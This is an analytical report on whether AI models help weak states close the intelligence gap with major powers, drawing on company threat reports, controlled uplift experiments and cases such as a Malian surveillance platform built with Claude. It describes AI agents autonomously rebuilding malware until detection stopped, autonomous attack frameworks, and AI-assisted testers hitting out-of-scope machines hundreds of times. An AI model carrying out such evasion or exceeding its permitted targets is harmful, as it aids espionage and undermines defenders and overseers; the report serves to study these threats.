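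So the group already had patience, prepared infrastructure and victims with poor security. It also had a reason to act, since Iran is at war with the United States. Sean Tufts of Claroty, which measured the $6, told Sabin that geopolitics is driving the increase in industrial hacking more than AI is. In August American agencies did warn that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States, but they did not identify the attackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

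Spoiling food does not gather intelligence, so none of this narrows the intelligence gap directly, but some steps in the same operations do serve intelligence. CyberAv3ngers could copy project files from the controllers, and these show how a plant works. Between August and October, GreenJuliett's infrastructure also probed firewalls in Bahrain, Israel, Jordan, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and GreenJuliett appears to be adding surveillance cameras to its targets. Access to a Gulf company's firewall can help an attacker read its traffic as well as damage its machinery, and a hacked camera can show who visits a ministry or whether a missile hit.

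Iran's espionage shows smaller gains from AI. The group MuddyWater, which the US military says is subordinate to Iran's intelligence ministry, used AI to develop four malware variants. In January 2026 it sent them in malicious Office documents to people and organisations in the Middle East and North Africa. APT42 used Gemini to find addresses and translate its messages. Both groups had already been doing this kind of spying for years. Leslie judged that AI has not made Iran "a fundamentally different cyber power" but has shortened the distance "between intent and action".

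### Russia

The most thorough use of AI for espionage in these accounts comes from a service that was already first-rate. Anthropic calls the operator GTG-20006. Its attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2020, without help from AI agents, that service's hackers hid a back door in an update to SolarWinds, a widely used network management program, and used it to get into nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies.

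Anthropic found that GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It also took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian without alerting the officials.

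It stole one drone company's complete development software for a vision system, which lets a drone interpret what its camera sees. Over several days, it took the system apart and recovered the design, the parts list, the suppliers the maker depends on and details of an unannounced product. This knowledge is immediately valuable to a state at war with Ukraine.

The hotel operation is an example of how hacking creates access. The operator broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and rerouted guests' connections through its own servers. Guests then saw prompts designed to get malware onto their laptops and phones. By combining the hotels' guest records with data stolen from devices, the Russians could identify Ukrainian officials and drone makers who were travelling. Earlier intelligence services did this by bribing a receptionist and getting a key to the room. Hackers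 also used hotel networks before AI, and in 2014 the security company Kaspersky described a group that specialised in it.

The way the operation stayed hidden does look new. Normally, when a security company learns to recognise a piece of malware, the hackers have to stop and build another. Defenders rely on this to raise attackers' costs. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its tools. When a tool was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the detections stopped, then prepared it for use again. People stepped in mostly to improve the workflows.

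Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". The qualification is reasonable, because the method defeats detection that recognises known files but does less against a defender who notices an account suddenly copying an entire mailbox. Still, the method saved the time of people who can write malware that goes unnoticed, and even a rich service has too little of that time.

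At the other stages, AI helped set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' machines and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A good service could already do all of this with more people. Anthropic does not say how many operators were involved or what the same team achieved without AI, so nobody outside the service can tell how much its output rose. The quality of the targets and the custom tools suggest that AI made an experienced team much more productive.

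Less skilled Russia-linked hackers have also used AI. OffSeq's *Russia-Linked ‘GreyVibe’ Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* describes a group of Russian speakers in the Moscow time zone, active since August 2025, whose targets include Ukraine's military and government. GreyVibe used ChatGPT, Gemini and other tools for malware, phishing and disguising its code, partly to make up for skills it lacked. It probably gained more in proportion than GTG-20006, since it started with less. But both groups appear to serve the same side, so Ukraine faces improvement among both Russia's elite hackers and its less skilled ones.

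### A free attack tool on both sides

In late 2026, a major power and a weaker state were both found to have the same AI tool, ARTEX. ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework, software that attacks a network so that its owner can find the weak points. It appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a free download. Once the user connects it to a large language model, some of its agents plan an attack as a series of steps that the software can check, and others carry out the steps.

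In late October Microsoft saw two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, start to use ARTEX. A month later Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, reported that Microsoft had also found four Chinese groups using it. One was Salt Typhoon, which had broken into major American phone companies by 2024. Microsoft stressed that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. *Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI testing tool in attacks* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026) reports that campaigns using it sometimes reached privileged access in under three hours, while Faisal says it took minutes. Either would be fast for a state service, though the ShinyHunters criminal with the stolen credential was about as quick.

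Recorded Future counted 1,506 servers running ARTEX on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November, in 58 countries. These servers are not confirmed attacks, and some probably belong to legitimate security testers. Records on one exposed server showed that the tool, working on its own, had issued roughly 7,000 commands, noted more than 1,000 facts about its targets and filed 54 findings, or about one finding for every 130 commands. That many failed attempts would exhaust a human hacker, but software can run them easily.

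Google's quarterly reports on the misuse of AI show how quickly attackers in general reached this point. In February Google reported that AI had made attackers more productive at research, deception and malware development in the last months of 2025. In May it described a move from early experiments to industrial-scale use. In September it reported that hackers were building AI into several stages of an attack at once, in systems that could make decisions without a person.

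On 16 November, Google announced that attackers had crossed a significant threshold, which its analysts call Stage 5. Mancini explains that at this stage AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator still involved. "Autonomous" in Google's announcement therefore applies to long stretches of an operation, such as building an attack from a software update, but a person still starts the operation with a goal in mind.

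Google's September cases involved groups from both strong and weak states. Besides APT42 and a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, they included several Chinese groups. One had spent years spying on academic, medical and military research institutions in North America. Another, Basin Castle, used language models to profile valuable targets, translate its approaches to them, write disguised malware and solve problems after breaking in. A third, APT24, used Gemini throughout its attacks and for propaganda. The Chinese groups had at least as many reported uses for the models as the Iranian or North Korean groups.

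### Whether the weaker services caught up

North Korean hacking groups have nearly caught up with Chinese groups in adopting AI tools. Chinese operators ran espionage led by AI agents in September 2025, and Microsoft first saw North Korean groups with a ready-made agent framework 13 months later. Chinese and North Korean groups were both using the program ARTEX within about four months of its release. These intervals are rough because first sightings depend on where investigators look, but a lead of months in using AI is small compared with the decades that separate the two countries' intelligence services in satellites and alliances.

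The cases contain no example of North Korea or Iran using AI and then obtaining a kind of secret that only major powers had obtained before. Salt Typhoon used its position inside American phone companies to collect call records in bulk and, in some cases, to reach the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. If a weaker state achieved something similar soon after adopting AI, that would be strong evidence that AI narrows the gap. More than 100 tailored phishing files, or a new set of rented servers, is evidence of greater effort but doesn't show that a state obtained better intelligence.

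The gap would also narrow if AI increased weaker states' hacking by a larger proportion than stronger states', even if it yielded no new kinds of secrets. The evidence is too thin to tell whether this has happened. Microsoft counts North Korean lures and Anthropic counts Russian targets, but nobody has published comparable figures from before and after any intelligence service adopted AI, let alone for both a strong and a weak service. The evidence doesn't cover American or allied hacking at all.

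The most plausible reading is that AI helped all of these services, and that the gap between the strong ones and those of North Korea and Iran changed little. North Korea and Iran already had hackers who could write malware and run long campaigns, which are the skills AI is best at supplying, so AI mostly gave them more of what they had. A partial exception is that AI has made industrial expertise easier for Iran to get, but Iran has so far used it for sabotage rather than intelligence collection. Russia's foreign intelligence service, with better access and better-chosen targets, gained at least as much from the same kind of model.

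The record does not include the states with the most to gain, whose cyber commands exist mainly on paper. A lone French-speaking activist showed this spring what AI might do for one of them. Using Claude and stolen account keys, the activist found a previously undocumented flaw in website software and used it to get into at least four sites. The activist also used them to take about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from another target. A small intelligence service with that ability and a list of foreign officials could start spying abroad almost from scratch.

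No such service appears among the cases that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Recorded Future describe. Some may be operating unnoticed or buying commercial spyware instead, and some may lack the necessary organisation, as Smeets thinks most cyber commands do. For now, states of this size appear mainly as victims, whose secrets have become easier to steal. The Russians took the North African registry, and the Changsha group took names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

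## Measuring what AI adds to an intelligence operation

The uplift from AI is the difference between how an operation went with AI and how it would have gone without it. Because the version without AI never took place, any uplift figure for a group such as GTG-20006 depends on a guess about what would have happened. To tell whether AI helped Russia's hackers more than Iran's, someone would have to know what each would have done without it.

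Without the model, the operators might have done the same work more slowly by hand, used another company's model, or not attempted the operation at all. Estimates of what the model added vary widely depending on which of these is assumed. Suppose a hacker who loses his Claude account can switch to a free model that does nine tenths of the same work. Claude itself has then given him very little, even though AI in general has given him a great deal. For the gap between states, the relevant comparison is between AI and no AI.

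U is a service's output with AI divided by its output without it. If a major power starts with ten times the output of a weaker state, the ratio of their outputs after both adopt AI is 10 × U(major) / U(weaker). Measuring only North Korea's U would therefore not show whether AI had narrowed its gap with a major power.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm an attacker causes with AI. Its investigators look at speed, scale and depth, which are better suited to measuring uplift in crime than in espionage.

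Speed is the easiest gain to see. One of the ShinyHunters criminals needed only hours to get from first entry to bulk theft at an enterprise software company. But speed can make an intelligence service lose its access. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, and that Google's analysts think such tools trade stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. Criminals who want a ransom within the week can accept that, but a service that hopes to read a foreign ministry's mail for years loses its access once the ministry notices.

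Scale means more targets or more data. A French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords that developers had left in the code. Another affiliate, whose AI agents did nearly all the work, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Criminals can sell almost anything they steal this way, but an intelligence service wants particular secrets, and the right official's mailbox can be worth more to it than the logins of forty companies.

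Depth seems to cover how far AI lets an attacker get into a network or a specialised subject. The Russians' days of work on the drone vision system are the best example and come closest to a measure of intelligence value. But an outsider can't tell whether Russian forces learned anything from the design that they hadn't already learned from drones they had shot down.

None of the three covers the quality of the intelligence. A stolen document is useful if it is true, contains something its reader did not know and arrives before the decision it concerns. Anthropic and the victim may see the theft, but only the thieves know what became of the document. The harm an operation does is a poor measure of the intelligence it gains. The attack on French refrigeration did tens of millions of euros of damage and yielded no secrets, while a copied cabinet paper may do no visible damage for years.

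### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts banned over a year, rather than single cases. It summarises what each account had done and matches it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, hiding and taking data, which produced 13,873 observations. It also scores each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or possible impact. Because the three are added rather than multiplied, someone who built working malware but had no known victim still scores above zero.

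The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, and 69 percent used Claude to build tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those accounts scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished dangerous users as clearly.

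Technical skill was a poor predictor of risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, so differences in skill account for only about 8 percent of the variation in that remainder. The number of techniques a user drew on was also a poor predictor. The median user drew on 16, which might have suggested a well-funded team five years earlier. The Chinese operators of GTG-1002, who scored the full 100, used 30, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues concluded that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart, meaning the software that let Claude run one stage of an attack after another and choose the next step itself.

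The evidence that orchestration distinguishes the best AI-using attackers is weaker than the evidence that skill does not. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count it across all the accounts, and their conclusion rests mostly on close study of one very capable group. Building orchestration software probably took considerable skill in 2025, but by September 2026 anyone could download something similar, so orchestration may already distinguish attackers less well. That favours weaker states, which can now copy what set the best AI-using hackers apart a year earlier, though they still have to know which networks to target.

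The study does not measure uplift, because it includes no attackers who worked without AI. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also warn that a score reflects how worrying a case is and does not predict whether the attack will succeed. The data are anonymous, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many of the 832 accounts belonged to state services.

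### Experiments with and without AI

Researchers can measure what AI adds by giving it to half of a group and withholding it from the rest. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, from novices to technically trained users, worked through three simulated cyberattacks, each a chain of steps. Half of them could consult models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

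AI made little measurable difference. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it, and most of the estimated gains were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests AI helped them get started and keep going more than it helped them finish. Refusals also hindered people with AI. Half of them had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of that half had to follow up three times or more.

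That result lasted only a few months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all, from prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. A person had to step in only when a process hung. People in the first trial had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, whereas the agent worked out the steps and carried them out. Nobody was defending the target systems, though, and Sperisen and colleagues now want tests with defenders who can detect attacks and respond.

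The newest study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a more realistic network. Its participants were 40 penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, matched in pairs by experience. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated organisation, which had an outer zone facing the internet and three inner networks behind a firewall.

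The testers with AI made 15.3 valid findings on average, against 5.6 for those without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen testers with AI found weaknesses in the internal networks, compared with three without it. This result is the closest to espionage, since organisations rarely keep secrets on internet-facing servers. The AI cost less than $10 per tester, about 5 percent of what the testers earned.

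The same AI agent working alone made 22 findings, more than the average tester in either group, but never reached the inner networks. It spent its time on one application that gave it no way in. A tester whose model had stalled on the same application told the model to try another, which did provide a way in.

Some results favoured people without AI. A tester without AI had the highest score in the study, 158, while the best score with AI was 135. Twelve of the 13 AI users who got inside went through the same application, and none got in through the gateway that two testers without AI used. If many intelligence services use the same few models to look for ways in, defenders may find it easier to guess which ones they will use.

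AI also made the testers less careful. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI acted against machines outside the permitted targets, 505 times in total, compared with two of the 20 without AI, who did so 8 times. In an intelligence operation, each such action is another chance of being detected. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the AI group's 411 claimed findings and about a fifth of the other group's 139. The AI group therefore produced nearly three times as many valid findings and about four times as many invalid ones, and an intelligence service would need staff to tell them apart.

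Two other comparisons included people of very different skill. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means finding out what a program does without its source code, as the Russians did with the stolen drone software. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs, one with AI help. The help brought novices up to the experts' level. Experts gained little, and the model's mistakes sometimes set them back, especially when they were looking for vulnerabilities. Participants were recruited in 2024 and 2025, so the models they used were much weaker than today's.

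NeuroGrid was a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrank steadily towards the top of the rankings, and the best human team solved more than the best AI team. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same contest, that AI helps elite teams and hinders beginners. Both conclusions are defensible, because the results for speed followed a different pattern: the top AI teams worked several times faster than the top human teams, while AI teams as a whole were slightly slower. The organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may already have been more motivated or more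 skilled.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

| Source | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Completion of the easiest attack up 18 percentage points; finishers 2.2 times faster | Up 5 points; 1.4 times faster |
| Basque and colleagues | Rate of understanding code up 98 percent | Almost no change |
| Help Net Security | AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, over all skill levels | 1.69 times in the top 5 percent, but several times faster |
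| Yu and colleagues | No novices took part | 2.7 times as many findings |

Novices gained more in every study that included them, although the differences in the first row are weak evidence. Part of the gap in gains comes from how the tests are designed. An expert who already solves most of the easy challenges has little room to improve, and a contest with a fixed list of problems cannot measure what an expert might do with the time saved.

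When an agent does the whole job, the user's skill hardly matters, at least against known flaws in unmonitored systems. Sperisen and colleagues put attacks that technically trained people had failed to carry out within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This narrows the skill gap, and many government servers are maintained badly enough for that to matter.

A major power keeps most of its secrets in its inner networks, where Yu and colleagues found that experienced people using AI did far better than experienced people or AI alone. *From assistance to autonomy* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 41 people in a live hacking contest, supports this. Teams gave AI more of the work as the contest went on, but something other than the model often limited how many problems they solved. A stronger model than DeepSeek's might have reached the inner networks alone, and RAND's first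 result went out of date so quickly that nobody should rely on Yu and colleagues' finding for long.

The experiments therefore suggest that AI helps newcomers improve quickly but gives North Korean and Iranian hackers, who are more like the experienced testers, no particular advantage over the stronger services.

### How company assessments changed

In January 2025 the companies were describing AI's contribution as limited. *Google's Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn't unlocked new attacks—yet* (Lazzaro, 2025) summarizes Google's view of the previous year in its title. Tech Monitor quotes Google's analysts as saying that AI let attackers "move faster and at higher volume". They compared its value to skilled hackers with that of existing ready-made attack toolkits, and thought it also helped less skilled hackers learn. North Korean users researched the South Korean military, among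 other subjects, but TechTarget reports that Google saw no one gain new capabilities from using Gemini.

By November, Google (2025) had revised its assessment and reported that attackers no longer used AI only to be more productive, but were also deploying malware that altered its own behaviour while running. Joyce, the vice-president of Google's threat intelligence group, was a little more cautious in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, describing attackers as experimenting with such malware. Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002 the same month.

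In May 2026 Google reported what it believed was the first zero-day exploit built with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. In September Google's analysts still had not seen attackers run a whole operation autonomously, but CyberInsider reports that the analysts had found an exposed server whose AI agents had sorted and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as cloud logins. The claim of a first fully automated attack followed less than ten weeks later.

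Much of this change is real. RAND's two studies, which used no threat data, show the same jump on identical tasks between the chatbots of 2025 and the agents of April 2026. But the companies also changed what they were measuring. In January 2025 Google was asking whether AI gave attackers new methods, and in November 2026 John Hultquist was still saying that the automated attacks used ordinary methods. The newer claims are about how little human labour an attack needs. A small service can gain a lot from needing less labour, even if it still can't do anything that a large service couldn't already do.

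### Biases in the companies' reports

A bias in this evidence distorts the estimated gap only if it affects one side's gains from AI more than the other's. Exaggerating every state's gains by the same factor would leave the ratio between states unchanged.

Companies have the clearest view of activity on their own systems. Google sees more than most because it also draws on Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. This probably helped it detect the zero-day, since Google does not think the exploit's author used Gemini, according to TechNadu's *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*. Chinese services can use capable Chinese models at home, where American companies cannot see them. Missing this use leads to underestimates of both China's gain from AI and the gap between China and weaker states.

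When intelligence services run models on their own machines, the capability gap between states can look wider than it is. Sanctioned states have good reason to avoid American hosts, and each North Korean or Iranian operation that uses a local model is missing from the count of weaker states' gains. Major powers also use local models, and have more chips to run them on, so the net effect is uncertain.

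Investigators also catch careless people more often than careful ones. The ShinyHunters affiliate who collected the 1.8 million apps exposed a server address and the credentials of several messaging bots. Much of what researchers know about ARTEX and the platform with the 23,800 secrets comes from servers left open. The best services make fewer such mistakes, although the exposure of GTG-20006 shows that they make some. The record therefore underrepresents what strong services do, which again makes the gap look narrower than it is.

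The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it reports the most notable and novel cases it found, not typical ones. A lone activist who attacks like a state is more notable than a large intelligence service that reads its usual targets' mail somewhat faster, so this selection probably exaggerates AI's benefit to weak attackers the most. Failed attempts to use AI are even less likely to be published. A small service that tried AI for a month and gave up would not make a case study, and omitting such services overstates the average gain for weaker states.

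The direction of bias from commercial interest is harder to determine. When Google announced the era of autonomous attacks on 16 November, it promoted its own product, Google AI Threat Defense, on the same page. A security seller benefits if customers think attackers of every kind have become more dangerous, which raises estimates of what AI adds for both stronger and weaker states. The claim that small attackers now have a state's reach is particularly useful for selling to companies that no major power would bother to attack, so on balance this too makes the gap look narrower. A company that sells models also wants its safeguards to look effective. Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models and pointed to their safeguards, but undetected misuse would produce the same report. Any such misuse lowers the estimate of what AI adds for the services that hide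 best, which are probably the stronger ones.

Most of these biases make AI look like more of a leveller than it is, but the biggest problem is that American, Chinese and British agencies publish almost nothing about what their own hackers and analysts do with AI. The figure of 2.7 from Yu and colleagues can serve as a rough guess at a weaker state's U. If a major power starts with a 10 to 1 advantage and gains nothing from AI, its advantage falls to 3.7 to 1. If it gains as much as the weaker state, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If it gains fivefold, because it has more compute and better access, the ratio grows to more than 18 to 1. The published evidence is compatible with all three outcomes.

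## Turning collected data into intelligence

Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an essay that the CIA published under a pen name, describes intelligence as two jobs that decision-makers delegate to a service, sensing the world and making sense of what it finds. AI models suit the second job well because it is largely reading, translating, sorting and writing. With a stolen mailbox, for example, someone has to find the few important messages among thousands of routine ones and explain them to a minister. A service with little money can now buy a great deal of this work, though how much it gains depends on what it has collected.

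### From an intercepted call to a report

Suppose a service has recorded a phone call between two foreign officials. It transcribes the call and translates it into a language its analysts read. It then decides whether the call deserves anyone's attention, which most calls do not. Next, it has to work out from two phone numbers and two voices who the speakers are, who employs them and whom else they talk to. Finally, someone writes a report that combines the call with other material and judges how reliable it is.

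Linguists used to do the first three steps more or less together. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) called the FBI's linguists the first line of analysis. They sorted through thousands of hours of intercepted calls and had to notice coded words and hints, because the speakers often suspected someone was listening.

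Even the FBI has had too few linguists to review everything it collects. According to an audit summarised by Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, the bureau had not listened to 1.2 million of the 4.8 million hours of audio it had captured, and had not read 14.2 million of its 46 million electronic files. One linguist listening for 1,500 hours a year would need 800 years to get through the unheard audio. The audit also found that the FBI employed fewer linguists than in 2005 and had missed its hiring goals in 12 of 14 critical languages.

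Engineers did most of the work of linking records to people, and analysts then drafted the reports. Phone companies, border posts and civil registries store names in different formats and spellings, and one person may own three SIM cards. Joining these records means writing software for each source and repairing it whenever the source changes.

Models can now do much of this work for a single operator. In one case, which Anthropic judged to be aligned with the Chinese government, someone who knew no Arabic used Claude to turn messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels in Syria into structured records in Chinese. Another user, apparently working for the Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor S2T, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. For each post, Claude returned the writer's likely location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence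 rating.

Speech in smaller languages is still difficult to transcribe. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) tested 37 speech recognition models on Bambara, the most widely spoken language in Mali, using an hour of professional recordings of the Malian constitution. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. The best model scored 46.76 percent, and several well-known multilingual models scored above 100 percent, which is possible because added words count as errors. A different model got only 13 percent of characters wrong, so many of its wrong words were probably off by a letter or two, and a search for a surname might still find the right call. But Diallo and colleagues consider formal speech in a clean recording the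 best case, and a phone call from a noisy market would be harder to transcribe.

Researchers in Bamako collected 612 hours of spontaneous Bambara speech, trained small models on it and published both (Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues, 2025, *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*). Any intelligence service, including Mali's, can use them for free. This may leave Mali worse off relative to other states, because a Malian officer can understand an intercepted Bambara call without software, whereas a foreign service needs scarce linguists. As the models improve, foreign services will depend less on those linguists, and the states that listen to communications worldwide are in the best position to benefit.

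### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

The clearest case of AI replacing engineers comes from Mali, a poor country whose government is fighting jihadists and separatists. Anthropic found that one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model as the "primary engineering workforce" for Lakana 360, a national surveillance platform. The customer was Mali's state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE).

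The platform targets all three of the country's mobile operators, which together serve roughly 25 million SIM cards. Its lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other parts recognise speakers by voice when they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings, watch for listed individuals inside a chosen area and match people against the national biometric registry. An officer can enter any phone number, and a language model writes a dossier on its owner. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The consultant designed the platform to get round that rule, so the dossier component skips the court-order check by default and keeps its data indefinitely.

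Claude designed and wrote the software, but a different model, running on the service's own machines, produces the dossiers. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost access to Claude, but ANSE kept the platform.

Anthropic could observe the platform's construction much better than its use. It gives no count of the dossiers ANSE has produced and no figures for how often the voice matching is right. The 25 million figure counts the SIM cards within reach, which is far more than anyone studies. If each carried five minutes of calls a day, the platform would take in one to two million hours of audio daily, depending on how many calls connect two of these cards. That is about as much as the FBI's whole backlog of unheard audio. Transcribing it all would take a lot of computing power, and the results in Bambara would be poor, so ANSE can probably transcribe only the calls of people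 it already suspects.

Anthropic also does not estimate what the platform would have cost without AI. Otherwise, ANSE would probably have bought an interception system from a foreign company rather than hired a large team of Malian programmers. If so, AI saved the service money and freed it from relying on a supplier whose government could block the sale.

One person was enough because the Malian state already had the hardest part, access to call records. Phone companies keep these records to bill their customers, and a state can compel companies on its own territory to hand them over. Claude wrote the software that reads the records.

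### What the same service could learn abroad

Lakana 360 would yield some foreign intelligence. ANSE could see which numbers in Abidjan or Paris an exiled politician's relatives call, and how often. Foreign diplomats, traders and soldiers also leave records when they use Malian SIM cards or roam on a Malian network. If one embassy made an unusual burst of calls, ANSE might infer that something is about to happen.

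The platform can't reach a call between two phones in Algiers, or a telegram inside the Algerian foreign ministry, because Mali's government has no authority over Algerian operators and ministries. An intelligence service can buy some of the access it lacks. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* describes suspected commercial surveillance vendors that exploit the links between phone operators to track people's locations, in operations that can go unnoticed for years. A customer of such a vendor learns where a phone is, which reveals much less than its owner's conversations would. Getting the rest takes satellites, cable taps, allies or hacking.

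Mali has plenty of access to data at home but very little abroad. AI labour therefore multiplies its domestic intelligence output but does little to change the ratio between its foreign intelligence and a major power's. It could do more to help Mali protect its own secrets, since the same domestic records might expose a foreign service's human sources in Bamako.

But the platform also creates a weakness. Before Lakana 360, a foreign hacker who wanted the calls, contacts and identities of most Malians would have had to break into three phone companies and a registry. If ANSE now keeps all this data together, one break-in could be enough. The Russian hackers got the North African identity records by taking over a single central account server.

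### A Chinese office and its templates

Chinese services use the same kind of labour on people outside China. Anthropic banned accounts it linked to a religious-affairs intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. The targets included senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans. One user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

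Claude processed sources in several languages, including WeChat, Weibo, LinkedIn and Facebook, and filled in Chinese-language templates with names such as "personnel research drafts" and "clue reports". Each template required the target's activities connected with China, any scandals, and *zhuashou*, literally a grab handle, meaning something officials could use as leverage over the person. The users also gathered birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings.

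Anthropic gives two accounts of the labour savings that do not quite match. According to its overview, a unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) repeated this account. The detailed case study describes one operator running four streams of work at once, but does not give the earlier number of analysts or a monthly count of investigations. The smaller claim, that one person with Claude did the work of a team, has better support.

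If the larger claim is true, the investigations must be thin. "Thousands" means at least 2,000 a month, or about 90 each working day. One operator would have about five minutes for each, and ten people would have less than an hour, including any checking. That is enough time to fill in a form from public profiles, but hardly enough to find out whether a rumour about a cardinal is true.

Other Chinese cases suggest that such methods have spread well beyond elite services. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to run a pipeline that queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents overseas, then wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same. AI fitted a bureaucracy that already worked from templates, although Horowitz's account of military innovation suggests that organisations struggle to absorb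 new tools.

In these cases, AI adds to the capabilities of a major power. China had the analysts, language schools and databases before it had Claude, and AI lets it watch more people for less money.

### Iranian handbooks on the US Navy

In another of Anthropic's cases, a user linked to Iran had Claude help build a program that compiled handbooks for identifying and tracking American naval forces in the region, with recommendations for targeting them. The program drew on names in the captions of public military photographs, identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, commercial satellite imagery and a list of public websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known flaws in satellite terminals and other shipboard equipment.

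Nothing in the handbooks was secret, so they fail Warner's test for intelligence. Collected in one place, though, scattered public facts can reveal what no single page does, such as which sailors serve together on which ship. Before AI, a room full of clerks could have done the same work that Claude made possible for one account.

The handbooks lose value quickly. They are more reliable for identifying a ship than for locating it on a given night, because a warship can switch off its transponder and a commercial satellite passes over only at intervals. Anthropic does not report whether any Iranian unit used the material. A second Iran-linked user automated the profiling of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, but that program only added public details to an existing list of targets.

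AI that makes public sources easier to analyse may favour closed states. The United States publishes photographs of its sailors and budgets for its ships, and its companies sell satellite images. Iran publishes much less about its own forces, so an American service using the same methods against Iran would find less. The United States could reduce what it reveals by removing names from photo captions and checking what its public websites disclose, which would cost little compared with the satellites it uses to watch Iran.

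### Invented facts and false suspects

In October 2025 West Midlands Police, an English force, sent a local safety committee an intelligence report on supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report mentioned a recent match between the club and West Ham United that never took place. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from Britain's chief police inspector, quotes an officer who blamed "an AI hallucination" from Microsoft's Copilot. The chief constable had told inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI. Gizmodo reported that he later admitted Copilot was the source, and that Microsoft could not reproduce the error.

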